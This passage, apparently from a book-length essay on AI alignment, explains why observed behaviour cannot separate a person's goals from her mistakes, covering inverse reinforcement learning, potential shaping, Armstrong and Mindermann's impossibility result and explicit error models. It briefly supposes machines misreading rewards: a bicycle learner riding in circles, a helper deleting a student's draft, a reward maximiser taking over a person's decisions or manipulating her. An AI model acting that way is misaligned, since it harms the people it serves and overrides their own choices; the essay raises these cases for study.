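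For example, someone might choose *a* from {*a*, *b*}, *b* from {*b*, *c*}, *c* from {*a*, *c*}, and *a* when all three are available. Her choices between pairs form a cycle, but *P\** ranks only *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. It leaves *a* and *c* unranked because she chose *c* from the pair and *a* from the larger menu.

*P\** has no cycles, provided that she chooses something from every finite menu. If it ranked *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, she could choose nothing from a menu of all three. But *P\** isn't always transitive, as the example shows, so it needn't be a preorder.

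In another of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that taking nothing is best for him, because he chose it from the full range, or that strawberry is best, because he chose it when the decision was manageable. *P\** leaves the two options unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that *P\** is the most informative relation that never ranks anything on a menu above an option the person chose from it. However, a single odd choice can remove a ranking from *P\**, and adding more situations can never restore it. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people, but the choices alone don't show which situations those are.

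A gap in an ordering and a changing mood can also produce the same *P\**. Suppose Mara's weight on career varies between 0.3 and 0.7 from day to day, with the rest on family, and she always picks the best option by that day's weight. *P\** then ranks one world above another exactly when it is worth more at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. *P\** would be the same if she had a single ordering that ranked worlds only when all those weights gave the same ranking, and she picked freely otherwise.

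A larger menu can distinguish between the two. Suppose she is offered A, S and the part-time remote job. As before, at any given weight, either A or S beats the remote job, so she will never take it if her mood sets the weight. She might take it if she has a gap in her preferences, because neither A nor S beats it at every weight.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Much of what Mara does takes many steps, and each step affects what she can do next. Computer scientists model this as a Markov decision process. It resembles Carroll and colleagues' model of Bob, but has one fixed reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which scores the step from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In *Algorithms for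 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from a policy known to be optimal.

A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it prescribes has at least as high a value as any other action, assuming the chooser follows the policy afterwards. Ng and Russell wrote this as linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy. If every reward is zero, all actions have equal value and all the inequalities hold. Zero rewards therefore fit any behaviour, just as someone indifferent between all baskets of goods might buy any of them. Ng and Russell excluded such answers by favouring rewards that made the observed action better than the next best by a wide margin, and penalising large rewards. These are sensible ways to choose between rewards, but the behaviour gives no reason to think the chosen rewards are the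 right ones.

Even rewards that explain the behaviour well can disagree about what the person enjoys. Suppose Mara walks to work through the park every morning, although she could go past a café. Both of these reward functions make the park route best:

| Step | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 2 | −8 |
| Park to office | 3 | 13 |
| **Total through the park** | **5** | **5** |
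| Home to café | 4 | 14 |
| Café to office | 0 | −10 |
| **Total past the café** | **4** | **4** |

Under function 1 she enjoys the walk to the park, but under function 2 she hates it and is delighted to leave. To get function 2, we give each place a number called a potential, here −10 for the park, 10 for the café and 0 for home and the office. We then take the number function 1 gives each step, add the potential of the place where the step ends and subtract the potential of the place where it starts.

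Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied this change, called potential shaping, in 1999. With discounting, and with Φ for the potential, the new reward is

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Over a long sequence, the potential added on reaching each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. They cited a program learning to ride a bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, and so learned to ride in circles.

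Potential shaping does little harm if we only want to rank worlds. It changes the totals of all histories with the same starting state by the same amount, so their order stays the same. It matters more if we want to know which parts of Mara's day are good for her.

Optimal behaviour hides more than this. If the café route were worth −100 instead of 4, Mara would still walk through the park. But if the park closed and she could stay at home for a reward of 0, she would go past the café in one case and stay at home in the other. Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave open:

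- Optimal behaviour leaves open every change to the rewards that keeps the same actions optimal.
- If the person deviates from the best action at random, at a rate that depends in a known way on how much is at stake, potential shaping remains possible. So does moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average.
- A ranking of all lotteries over whole histories leaves open only the unit, a constant and potential shaping, apart from rewards for steps that can never happen.

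Moving reward between an action's possible results can leave its average reward unchanged but mislead a machine when the probabilities change. Suppose a picnic is equally likely to have sun or rain. Rewards of 10 for sun and 0 for rain average 5, the same as a reward of 5 for each. If the chance of sun rises to 80 per cent, the first average rises to 8 while the second stays at 5.

An observer can learn more by changing the environment. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an experimenter can narrow down an optimal agent's rewards by designing new decision problems for it, until little remains unknown except the zero point and unit. This resembles varying the odds of a lottery until Tom is indifferent. However, it requires more control over someone's life than most people would accept.

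Most of these results assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step, which doesn't fit people who plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one when it is near. Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) found that when agents discount in other ways, their behaviour generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the policy that best serves them.

### What mink will pay for

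Behaviour is nearly the only evidence we have of what animals want. In the 1980s the zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins proposed measuring their wants with a method from economics, by seeing how hard they would work for different things. Food provides a standard of comparison, since animals plainly need it.

Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough (2001) used the method in *Frustrations of Fur-Farmed Mink*. They gave 16 mink access to seven compartments. One had a pool of water, and others had a raised platform, an extra nest site, toys, new objects or a tunnel. The seventh was empty, to show how hard the mink would work just for more space. The researchers made entry harder by adding weights of up to 1.25 kilograms to the doors. Although breeders had kept the animals' ancestors in captivity for about 70 generations, the mink worked hardest for the pool.

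The researchers then shut the mink out of some of the resources for 24 hours at a time and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Losing the pool raised their cortisol about as much as losing food did. Losing the extra nest site or the empty compartment had no such effect.

The experiment is strong evidence that these mink wanted the pool more than the other compartments, and that they wanted more than extra space, but it doesn't establish why they wanted the pool. Wild mink hunt in water, so they may have come to swim, to search for prey or both, and a fur farmer who provided a pool too shallow for one of these might not satisfy them. The mink also had to open the door on every visit, so they could respond to a heavier door by coming less often and staying longer. A drop in visits therefore needn't mean that a mink wants the pool less.

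A ranking of compartments also can't show how bad it is to go without the best one, because even an animal with every comfort would like something most. The cortisol results matter because they suggest that losing the pool was stressful, although excitement and exertion can raise cortisol too. The mink had learned what a pool was like, so we can't infer from the results how much a farmed mink misses a pool it has never seen.

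The experiment also doesn't show that mink have complete orderings. It measures the effort a mink will make to reach each compartment as a number, and numbers always produce a complete ranking. To look for a gap in the ordering, researchers could find two compartments that a mink enters about equally often and give each a light door and a slightly heavier one. If the mink always used the lighter door to reach a given compartment, it could evidently feel the difference. If it still went to both compartments when only one had its light door open, the two wouldn't be tied. But the mink might just want different things at different hours, and unlike Mara, it couldn't tell the researchers if it did.

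## Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Suppose Mara walks to the shop for tea, finds she has left her purse at home, and walks back with nothing. Most people watching would say she wanted tea and made a mistake. An observer who assumes she never makes mistakes would have to say she wanted a walk. Once we allow for mistakes, we have to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it from her behaviour, which depends on both.

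In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate an agent's goals from its mistakes without further assumptions. They also argued that adding a general preference for simple explanations is not enough.

### Planners and compatible pairs

The model is a Markov decision process without a fixed reward function. The person follows a policy π, and each candidate reward function *R* gives every action in every state a number from −1 to 1. A *planner* *p* is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner represents all of the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

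The observer in this model already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further watching adds no information. An experimenter can remove much of the ambiguity about a rational chooser's rewards by changing the environment, but that doesn't help here.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

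Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. The obvious response is to exclude planners that ignore their goals, since they hardly count as planners. Most of the paper is about whether a general principle could exclude them.

### Tea over coffee

In the smallest case there is one state and two actions, and Mara takes tea rather than coffee. Three pairs that the paper calls degenerate all fit:

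| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

A machine pursuing the reward in the second row would bring her tea, and one pursuing the reward in the third would bring her coffee. A machine pursuing the reward in the first row would have no reason to bring either.

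The greedy pair looks like common sense here, because people who choose tea usually like it. It looks stranger when applied to the trip to the shop. It assigns reward to whatever Mara did, which implies that she wanted to leave her purse on the table, walk to the shop without it and turn back, and that she can never make a mistake. According to the indifferent pair she wanted nothing, and according to the anti-greedy pair she took the worst available action at every step. All three predict her behaviour exactly as well as the ordinary explanation, that she wanted tea and is forgetful.

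### What a wrong guess can cost

The *regret* of a policy π is the expected reward lost by following π instead of the best policy. For a reward function *R*, Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub> − *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>*R*</sub>, where *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>*R*</sub> is the expected total reward from following π and *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub> is the highest expected total reward of any policy.

Suppose a machine chooses Mara's drink. If tea is worth 1 to her and coffee −1, bringing coffee has a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the values are reversed, bringing tea has the same regret. The machine can limit its expected regret to 1 in both cases by tossing a coin.

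No policy can guarantee better than that. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. The bound holds because every reward function has a negative. Let *M* be the largest possible regret, and suppose policy π′ has that regret under *R*. Under −*R*, the best policy does at least as well as π′. So for any policy π,

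Reg(π, *R*) + Reg(π, −*R*) ≥ (*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub> − *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>*R*</sub>) + (*V*<sup>π</sup><sub>*R*</sub> − *V*<sup>π′</sup><sub>*R*</sub>) = *M*,

and at least one of the two regrets must be *M*/2 or more.

Behaviour does not rule out any reward function, so a machine that finds a compatible pair and maximises its reward function may incur a regret this large. This is the worst case, and the same bound applies to a machine that does nothing.

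*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result about a machine that has an archive of someone's life. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but require different actions, any procedure based only on the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, even if more records of the same kind are added.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

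Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument that this doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs has two steps:

1. Any compatible pair yields the behaviour when we apply its planner to its reward function. So a program for the simplest compatible pair becomes a program for the behaviour with one short added instruction.
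2. Another short instruction turns a program for the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, the instruction is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the behaviour program would do, and to maximise immediate reward.

The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the simplest compatible pair. If the simplest takes a million bits and the added instructions take 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

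It is also hard to distinguish a reward function from its opposite by simplicity. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose a realistic account of Mara is that she loves her father and usually manages to look after him. Another account of almost the same length explains the same behaviour, including her phone calls to him every Sunday, by saying that she wants him neglected and usually fails to bring that about.

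How simple something is depends on the programming language used to describe it. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the realistic pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Switching from one language to another changes a thing's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate or negated one never adds more than *c* to its length, and they prove their claims for such languages. The proofs depend mostly on this definition, so the main question is whether ordinary languages meet it with a small *c*. They probably do, because the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares the available actions.

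The paper's claims vary in how firmly it establishes them:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function is compatible with the behaviour | Proved |
| Acting on a compatible reward function may incur at least half the worst regret | Proved, using the theorem of Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair | "Semi-formal" for a "reasonable" language, proved for a *c*-reasonable one |
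| Negating planner and reward leaves the complexity about the same | "Semi-formal" for a "reasonable" language, proved for a *c*-reasonable one |
| A realistic pair is well above the minimum complexity | Conjecture |

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour program. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet this requirement.

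### Is the realistic account longer?

Much of the argument depends on the conjecture, because the paper's proofs do not rule out that the realistic pair is the simplest. In that case, a search for the shortest compatible pair would find it. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because the shortest program for the behaviour would run the realistic planner on the realistic reward function.

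Small differences in length can also matter a lot, because a standard way to turn simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. If negating the realistic pair adds 20 bits, the negated pair is about a million times less probable. But the proofs don't guarantee that the negated pair is longer. Negating it again gives back the original, so in some languages the account in which Mara wants her father neglected is shorter.

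Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. First, a realistic pair has to specify how biased someone is in every situation. In the experiment where students' social security numbers affected what they would pay, for example, it would have to account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what counts as a mistake vary. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. People disagree about which answers to Allais's problems are rational, and the order of questions can change what someone reports about her own values. A realistic pair would therefore contain information about both the person who behaved and whoever judged the behaviour. Third, people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

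The first argument is weak because a full description of a person's behaviour is already very long, so the length of a realistic pair matters only if it exceeds the length of that description. The third is weak because people can fail to find a short program that exists. The second is better because it gives a reason to think that separating goals from mistakes requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

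Physicists expect a search for simple theories to lead to the real laws, even though we could also describe the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a single law listing everything that happens. If Mara's brain contained a reward function and a separate process that planned how to maximise it, a search for the simplest account of her behaviour might likewise find them. But human brains probably aren't organised like that. If many interacting processes produce her behaviour, the shortest description of them needn't separate goals from mistakes, in which case the conjecture is likely to be true.

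### Christiano's easy problem

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considers it wide open.

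Christiano argues that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, is not enough for improving on an expert. A perfectly accurate model of an expert lets a machine do what the expert would do, but no better. To do better, the machine needs a model of human error, so that it can work out which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to correct. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought, and expects it to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

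He accepts that simple error models work in narrow areas where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also warns against asking what the human brain is optimising, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people want a machine to pursue for them.

Christiano's problem is less demanding than the one in Theorem 1, because a reasonable approximation would count as a solution. The theorem implies that solving his problem requires some assumption that isn't in the table, but it doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable.

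### Assumptions that people share

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can often tell what someone was trying to do even when they fail. A shopkeeper who sees a customer pat her pockets at the till can tell that she meant to pay but forgot her purse.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to the shopkeeper too. Since people often agree about who made a mistake, they must share assumptions that come from neither observation nor simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, which concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that a person who looks surprised and annoyed by a result probably didn't want it. They hope that a machine could start with a few such assumptions and infer the rest from data. Armstrong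 later proposed a particular set.

This is probably the most important reply, because it turns an impossibility result into a task. The task may still be hard. People make these judgements as easily as they recognise faces, but that doesn't make them easy to program. A few simple rules may also exclude less than we hope. Banning the three degenerate pairs individually would still allow mixtures of them. People also agree more about forgotten purses than about Allais's lotteries, so a machine that relied on shared assumptions would have the least guidance in the cases where people most need help.

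Asking Mara what she wanted still requires assumptions. Her answer is also behaviour, and any reward function can be paired with a planner that makes her say "I forgot my purse". *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable declarations of preference among the things that could settle which world we are in. Treating a declaration as reliable is a normative assumption, though a far more modest one than assuming she never makes mistakes.

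### Looking inside the head

Theorem 1 concerns what a person does, so evidence about how her brain produces the behaviour could add information. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means the better hand wins the money.

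Suppose a poker player calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If we could read her thoughts like a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

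To do so, we would have to know that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning. This is the symbol grounding problem again, this time for a brain, which has no labels. Evidence from the brain can still rule out some explanations. The anti-greedy account of Mara would be hard to believe if nothing in her brain worked out which action was worst. But to use such evidence, we would need to know roughly what that calculation looks like in a brain, and which brain processes count as wanting something rather than, say, fearing it or doing it from habit.

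### Giving planners a probability

Another reply is that we don't have to treat every planner as equally plausible. An observer needs a probability for each planner to calculate how likely some behaviour is under a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but argue that the observer can't learn these probabilities from behaviour. A reasonable guess may still be good enough in practice.

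More observations of someone's choices help us infer their preferences if their mistakes are random, but not if they are consistent. Suppose we start with no idea whether Mara prefers tea or coffee, and think there is a 95 per cent chance that she takes the one she likes better. When she takes tea, we should be 95 per cent sure that she prefers it. If each choice carries a separate 5 per cent risk of a mistake, ten cups of tea in a row make us practically certain. But suppose the 5 per cent is the chance that she *always* takes the drink she likes less, perhaps because she grew up thinking of coffee as an extravagance. Then we should still be only 95 per cent sure after ten thousand cups of tea.

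A bias can even make an agent's rewards easier to infer, if we know what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which some irrational agents revealed more about their rewards than rational ones did. In one, a rational agent always makes a detour to reach a large reward, whatever a smaller reward nearby is worth. A short-sighted agent heads for the smaller reward whenever it is worth anything, so an observer who knows the agent is short-sighted can tell from its route whether it values that reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of research in economics and computer science, there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs.

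How much an observer can infer about someone's preferences depends on the planner he assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an observer watching someone who is still finding out what she likes. If he assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, he can learn which action is best for her, but not how much better it is than the others. If he assumes instead that she comes to choose each action with a probability that rises with its reward according to a known formula, he can estimate all the rewards, apart from a constant he must fix in advance. That formula excludes someone who favours worse actions. If the observer allowed for that possibility, reversed rewards would fit her choices equally well.

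*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people whose perceptions are biased. Suppose Mara is choosing between two cafés that serve good coffee 80 per cent and 40 per cent of the time, but she fails to notice half of the good cups. She will behave exactly like an unbiased customer choosing between cafés that serve good coffee 40 per cent and 20 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only which café she visits can't reliably tell whether she is biased.

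The observer may do better by intervening. Suppose Mara has confirmation bias, so she tends to overlook a café's bad cups once she is confident in it. If the observer arranges a long series of bad cups, an unbiased customer will leave but Mara will stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of bad cups is enough if she starts out confident enough. The test fails for a customer who misses half the good cups, because that customer notices every bad one, just as an unbiased customer would. Whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias is an open question.

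This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how a person would respond to any intervention. The test works because there are only two kinds of customer to tell apart, and both want good coffee. It couldn't rule out a customer who liked bad coffee, because that customer would stay too.

### Prediction and help

A machine that only has to predict Mara doesn't need to separate her goals from her mistakes, since the degenerate pairs predict her perfectly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong responds by distinguishing prediction from his own aim, which is to identify people's preferences in order to satisfy them. Predicting what people will do, even accurately, doesn't determine what would satisfy their preferences.

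Prediction is enough for many purposes. A machine that copies a good driver can drive well without a theory of what drivers want. But to help Mara, rather than do what she would have done anyway, a machine has to judge when she is going wrong. Even reminding her to take her purse assumes that she didn't mean to leave it. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests that a machine unsure of someone's preferences could default to increasing her agency (her power to act for herself). This default would often be sensible, and a mistaken purse reminder does little harm. But it is also a normative assumption, and it doesn't settle what to do when more choice in one part of her life means less in another.

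The same ambiguity makes it hard to say when a machine is manipulating someone. Suppose Mara buys a gadget only after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Perhaps she is rational and wants gadgets whenever she has seen such an advertisement, or perhaps she never wanted it and the advertisement interfered with her planning. Both accounts predict the same purchases, but a machine that accepted the first would count the advertisement as harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. We must already know her reward function to apply this definition. The definition also has no natural baseline, so failing to make an imperfect person fully rational counts as overriding her too. A machine that maximised her reward function would also have reason to take over any decision she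 was likely to make badly.

### Gaps that look like mistakes

The planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's model takes a single reward function that ranks every option, so any gap in Mara's preferences has to be explained as a feature of her planner. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how this could mislead a machine. A rational person forced to choose between incomparable options might weigh her competing aims slightly differently each time. She would seem to have limited rationality to an observer who assumes she has one utility function.

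Suppose, as before, that Mara's gap covers weights on career from 0.3 to 0.7. If she draws a weight at random from that range whenever she has to choose, she will take the better-paid job abroad over staying three times out of four. The observer concludes that she prefers the job and makes a mistake a quarter of the time. A machine that corrected this "mistake" would send her abroad every time.

### Hume's gap

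In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of this problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

The comparison with Hume is only partly right. "Mara wants tea" describes Mara and could be true even if nobody ought to give her any. In this respect the theorem is closer to David Lewis's puzzle about how to work out what Karl believes and wants. But Hume's point does apply to the word "mistake". If leaving her purse behind was a mistake, then by her own standards Mara ought to have brought it. If facts about her brain settle which standards are hers, the theorem is about the limits of one kind of evidence, and better neuroscience might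 overcome them. If they don't, somebody has to decide what to count as her standards, however good neuroscience becomes.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's point to a later step, objecting that inverse reinforcement learning treats facts about how people behave as instructions for how a machine should behave. It calls this "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice". The objection would stand even if a machine knew exactly what Mara wanted. She might want her brother to suffer for leaving their father's care to her, but that wouldn't mean the machine should make him suffer.

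## Inferring goals with an explicit model of human error

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of Mara's actions were mistakes, so to infer her goals he has to assume something about how she errs. The usual method is to write that assumption as a formula that gives the probability of each action open to her under each goal she might have. The observer starts with a probability for each goal. After watching her act, he applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have acted as she did, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

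### Noisy choice

The most common formula assumes that people tend to choose better options and that their mistakes are random. The probability that Mara chooses an option *x* is proportional to exp(*βu*(*x*)), where *u*(*x*) is its utility and *β* measures how reliably she chooses. With two options, this becomes

*P*(*x* rather than *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)])).

If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to always choosing the better option. Economists call this the logistic choice model, which goes back to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. Computer scientists call someone who fits it Boltzmann-rational.

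If staying is worth 1 more to Mara than the job and *β* is 1, the probability that she stays is 73 per cent. The probability is the same if staying is worth only 0.5 more but *β* is 2, because the formula depends only on the product of the two numbers. An observer who knows how often she stays therefore can't tell whether she has a strong preference and chooses erratically, or has a weak preference and chooses carefully. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, set *β* to 1, since any other value would only rescale the utilities.

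That is harmless as long as *β* is the same for every choice. But suppose Mara picks coffee over tea 88 per cent of the time and, when her friend asks month after month, staying over the job 73 per cent of the time. With a single *β*, the inferred difference between coffee and tea is twice as large as the difference between the two lives. She almost certainly finds drinks easier to judge, but the formula can't represent that unless the observer gives each kind of choice its own *β*, and he can't infer those values from her choices.

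### After Mara turns down the job

Suppose an observer thinks Mara's weight on career, *w*, could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability. Mara then turns down the better-paid job abroad (A+) and stays with her father (S). Staying is worth 3 − 2*w* to her and the job is worth 1 + 3*w*, so staying is better by 2 − 5*w*, which is 1, −0.5 or −2 respectively.

| Weight on career | Probability before | Chance of refusing if *β* = 1 | Probability after | Probability after if *β* = 5 |
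|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 73% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 38% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 12% | 10% | under 0.1% |

With *β* at 1, her refusal lowers the observer's average estimate of her weight from 0.5 to 0.35. With *β* at 5, the same refusal nearly settles the question. How much he learns from her choice depends on how reliable he had assumed she was.

He can include other kinds of error in the same calculation. Suppose there was an even chance that Mara wrongly believed she couldn't get a visa, and that with this belief she would have refused whichever of the three weights she had. Her refusal then raises the probability of the false belief from 50 to 71 per cent. The probabilities of the three weights change much less than before, to 41, 33 and 26 per cent, because the false belief would explain the refusal whatever her preferences were.

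### Doughnuts and vegetarian food

Random error is a poor description of many human mistakes. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake each time, and an observer who treats mistakes as random will conclude that she prefers to smoke. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for false beliefs and temptation as well as random error.

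They modelled temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward that is *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so someone who can have $100 now will take it. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth about $3.20 and the $110 about $3.40, so she plans to wait for the $110. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, whereas a *sophisticated* planner does and avoids the temptation if she can.

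In their example, Alice and Beth walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Both would rather eat at the café. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route there, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

The program starts with a range of possible people, each with particular utilities, beliefs, a discount rate, a noise level and a type of planning, and uses Bayes' rule to find which best explain a route. Alice's route suggests that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, since she set off towards it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop turns out to be closed, another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading there without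 knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program with human judges in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people rated explanations of a route, knowing that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and to avoiding it for Beth's.
- In the second, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. For each route, the same three kinds of explanation came top for the program and for people, with false beliefs and ordinary preferences ahead of temptation.
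- In the third, 50 people saw a walker eat doughnuts on two days out of three and take Beth's detour to the café on the other. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the judges agreed. A program without temptation concluded that the walker preferred doughnuts.

The third result is weaker than it looks. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. If each judge gave a single yes-or-no answer, the margin should be nearer 14. The result is still evidence that people don't just count choices, because counting would have favoured doughnuts.

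The walkers were also fictional, so they had no true preferences against which to check the inferences. The experiments show that the program's inferences about simple scenes are somewhat like people's. This is useful if people are good at inferring preferences, but less so if they share a bias. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement and for tests in more realistic settings.

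### Learning the errors from data

Researchers can include temptation and false beliefs in a model because psychologists have already described them. People presumably make other systematic mistakes that nobody has described. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to train a neural network to learn from examples how a person plans.

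One of their examples is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting instead might decide that she enjoys writing all night, and a machine that believed this could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

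Because any goal fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything, the researchers needed assumptions to rule out the absurd combinations. Their first was that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar situations. By itself this isn't enough, since someone who always minimises the negative of her true reward also plans in the same way everywhere. They added one of two further assumptions:

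- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and then adjusts its planning and its estimate of the rewards to fit what she does.
- The observer already knows what she wants in some tasks. The network learns her way of planning from those tasks and uses it to infer her rewards in the others.

Both are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said would be needed. The first, about similar situations, is stronger than it may seem because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who is overconfident about deadlines may be timid with money.

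They tested the method on simulated planners in small grid worlds. Some planners were naive or sophisticated about temptation, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, which lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of human error did better overall. Better networks could change that result, but the assumptions would still be needed.

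Another approach is to specify the type of error in advance and learn only its details. Reddy and colleagues did this in 2018 for people who misunderstand how a machine responds to its controls. Someone new to a robotic arm may steer it towards the wrong cup, and a helper that treats every movement as intended will hand them that cup. The helper can infer the goal more accurately if it also estimates how the person thinks the controls work.

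### What a wrong error model costs

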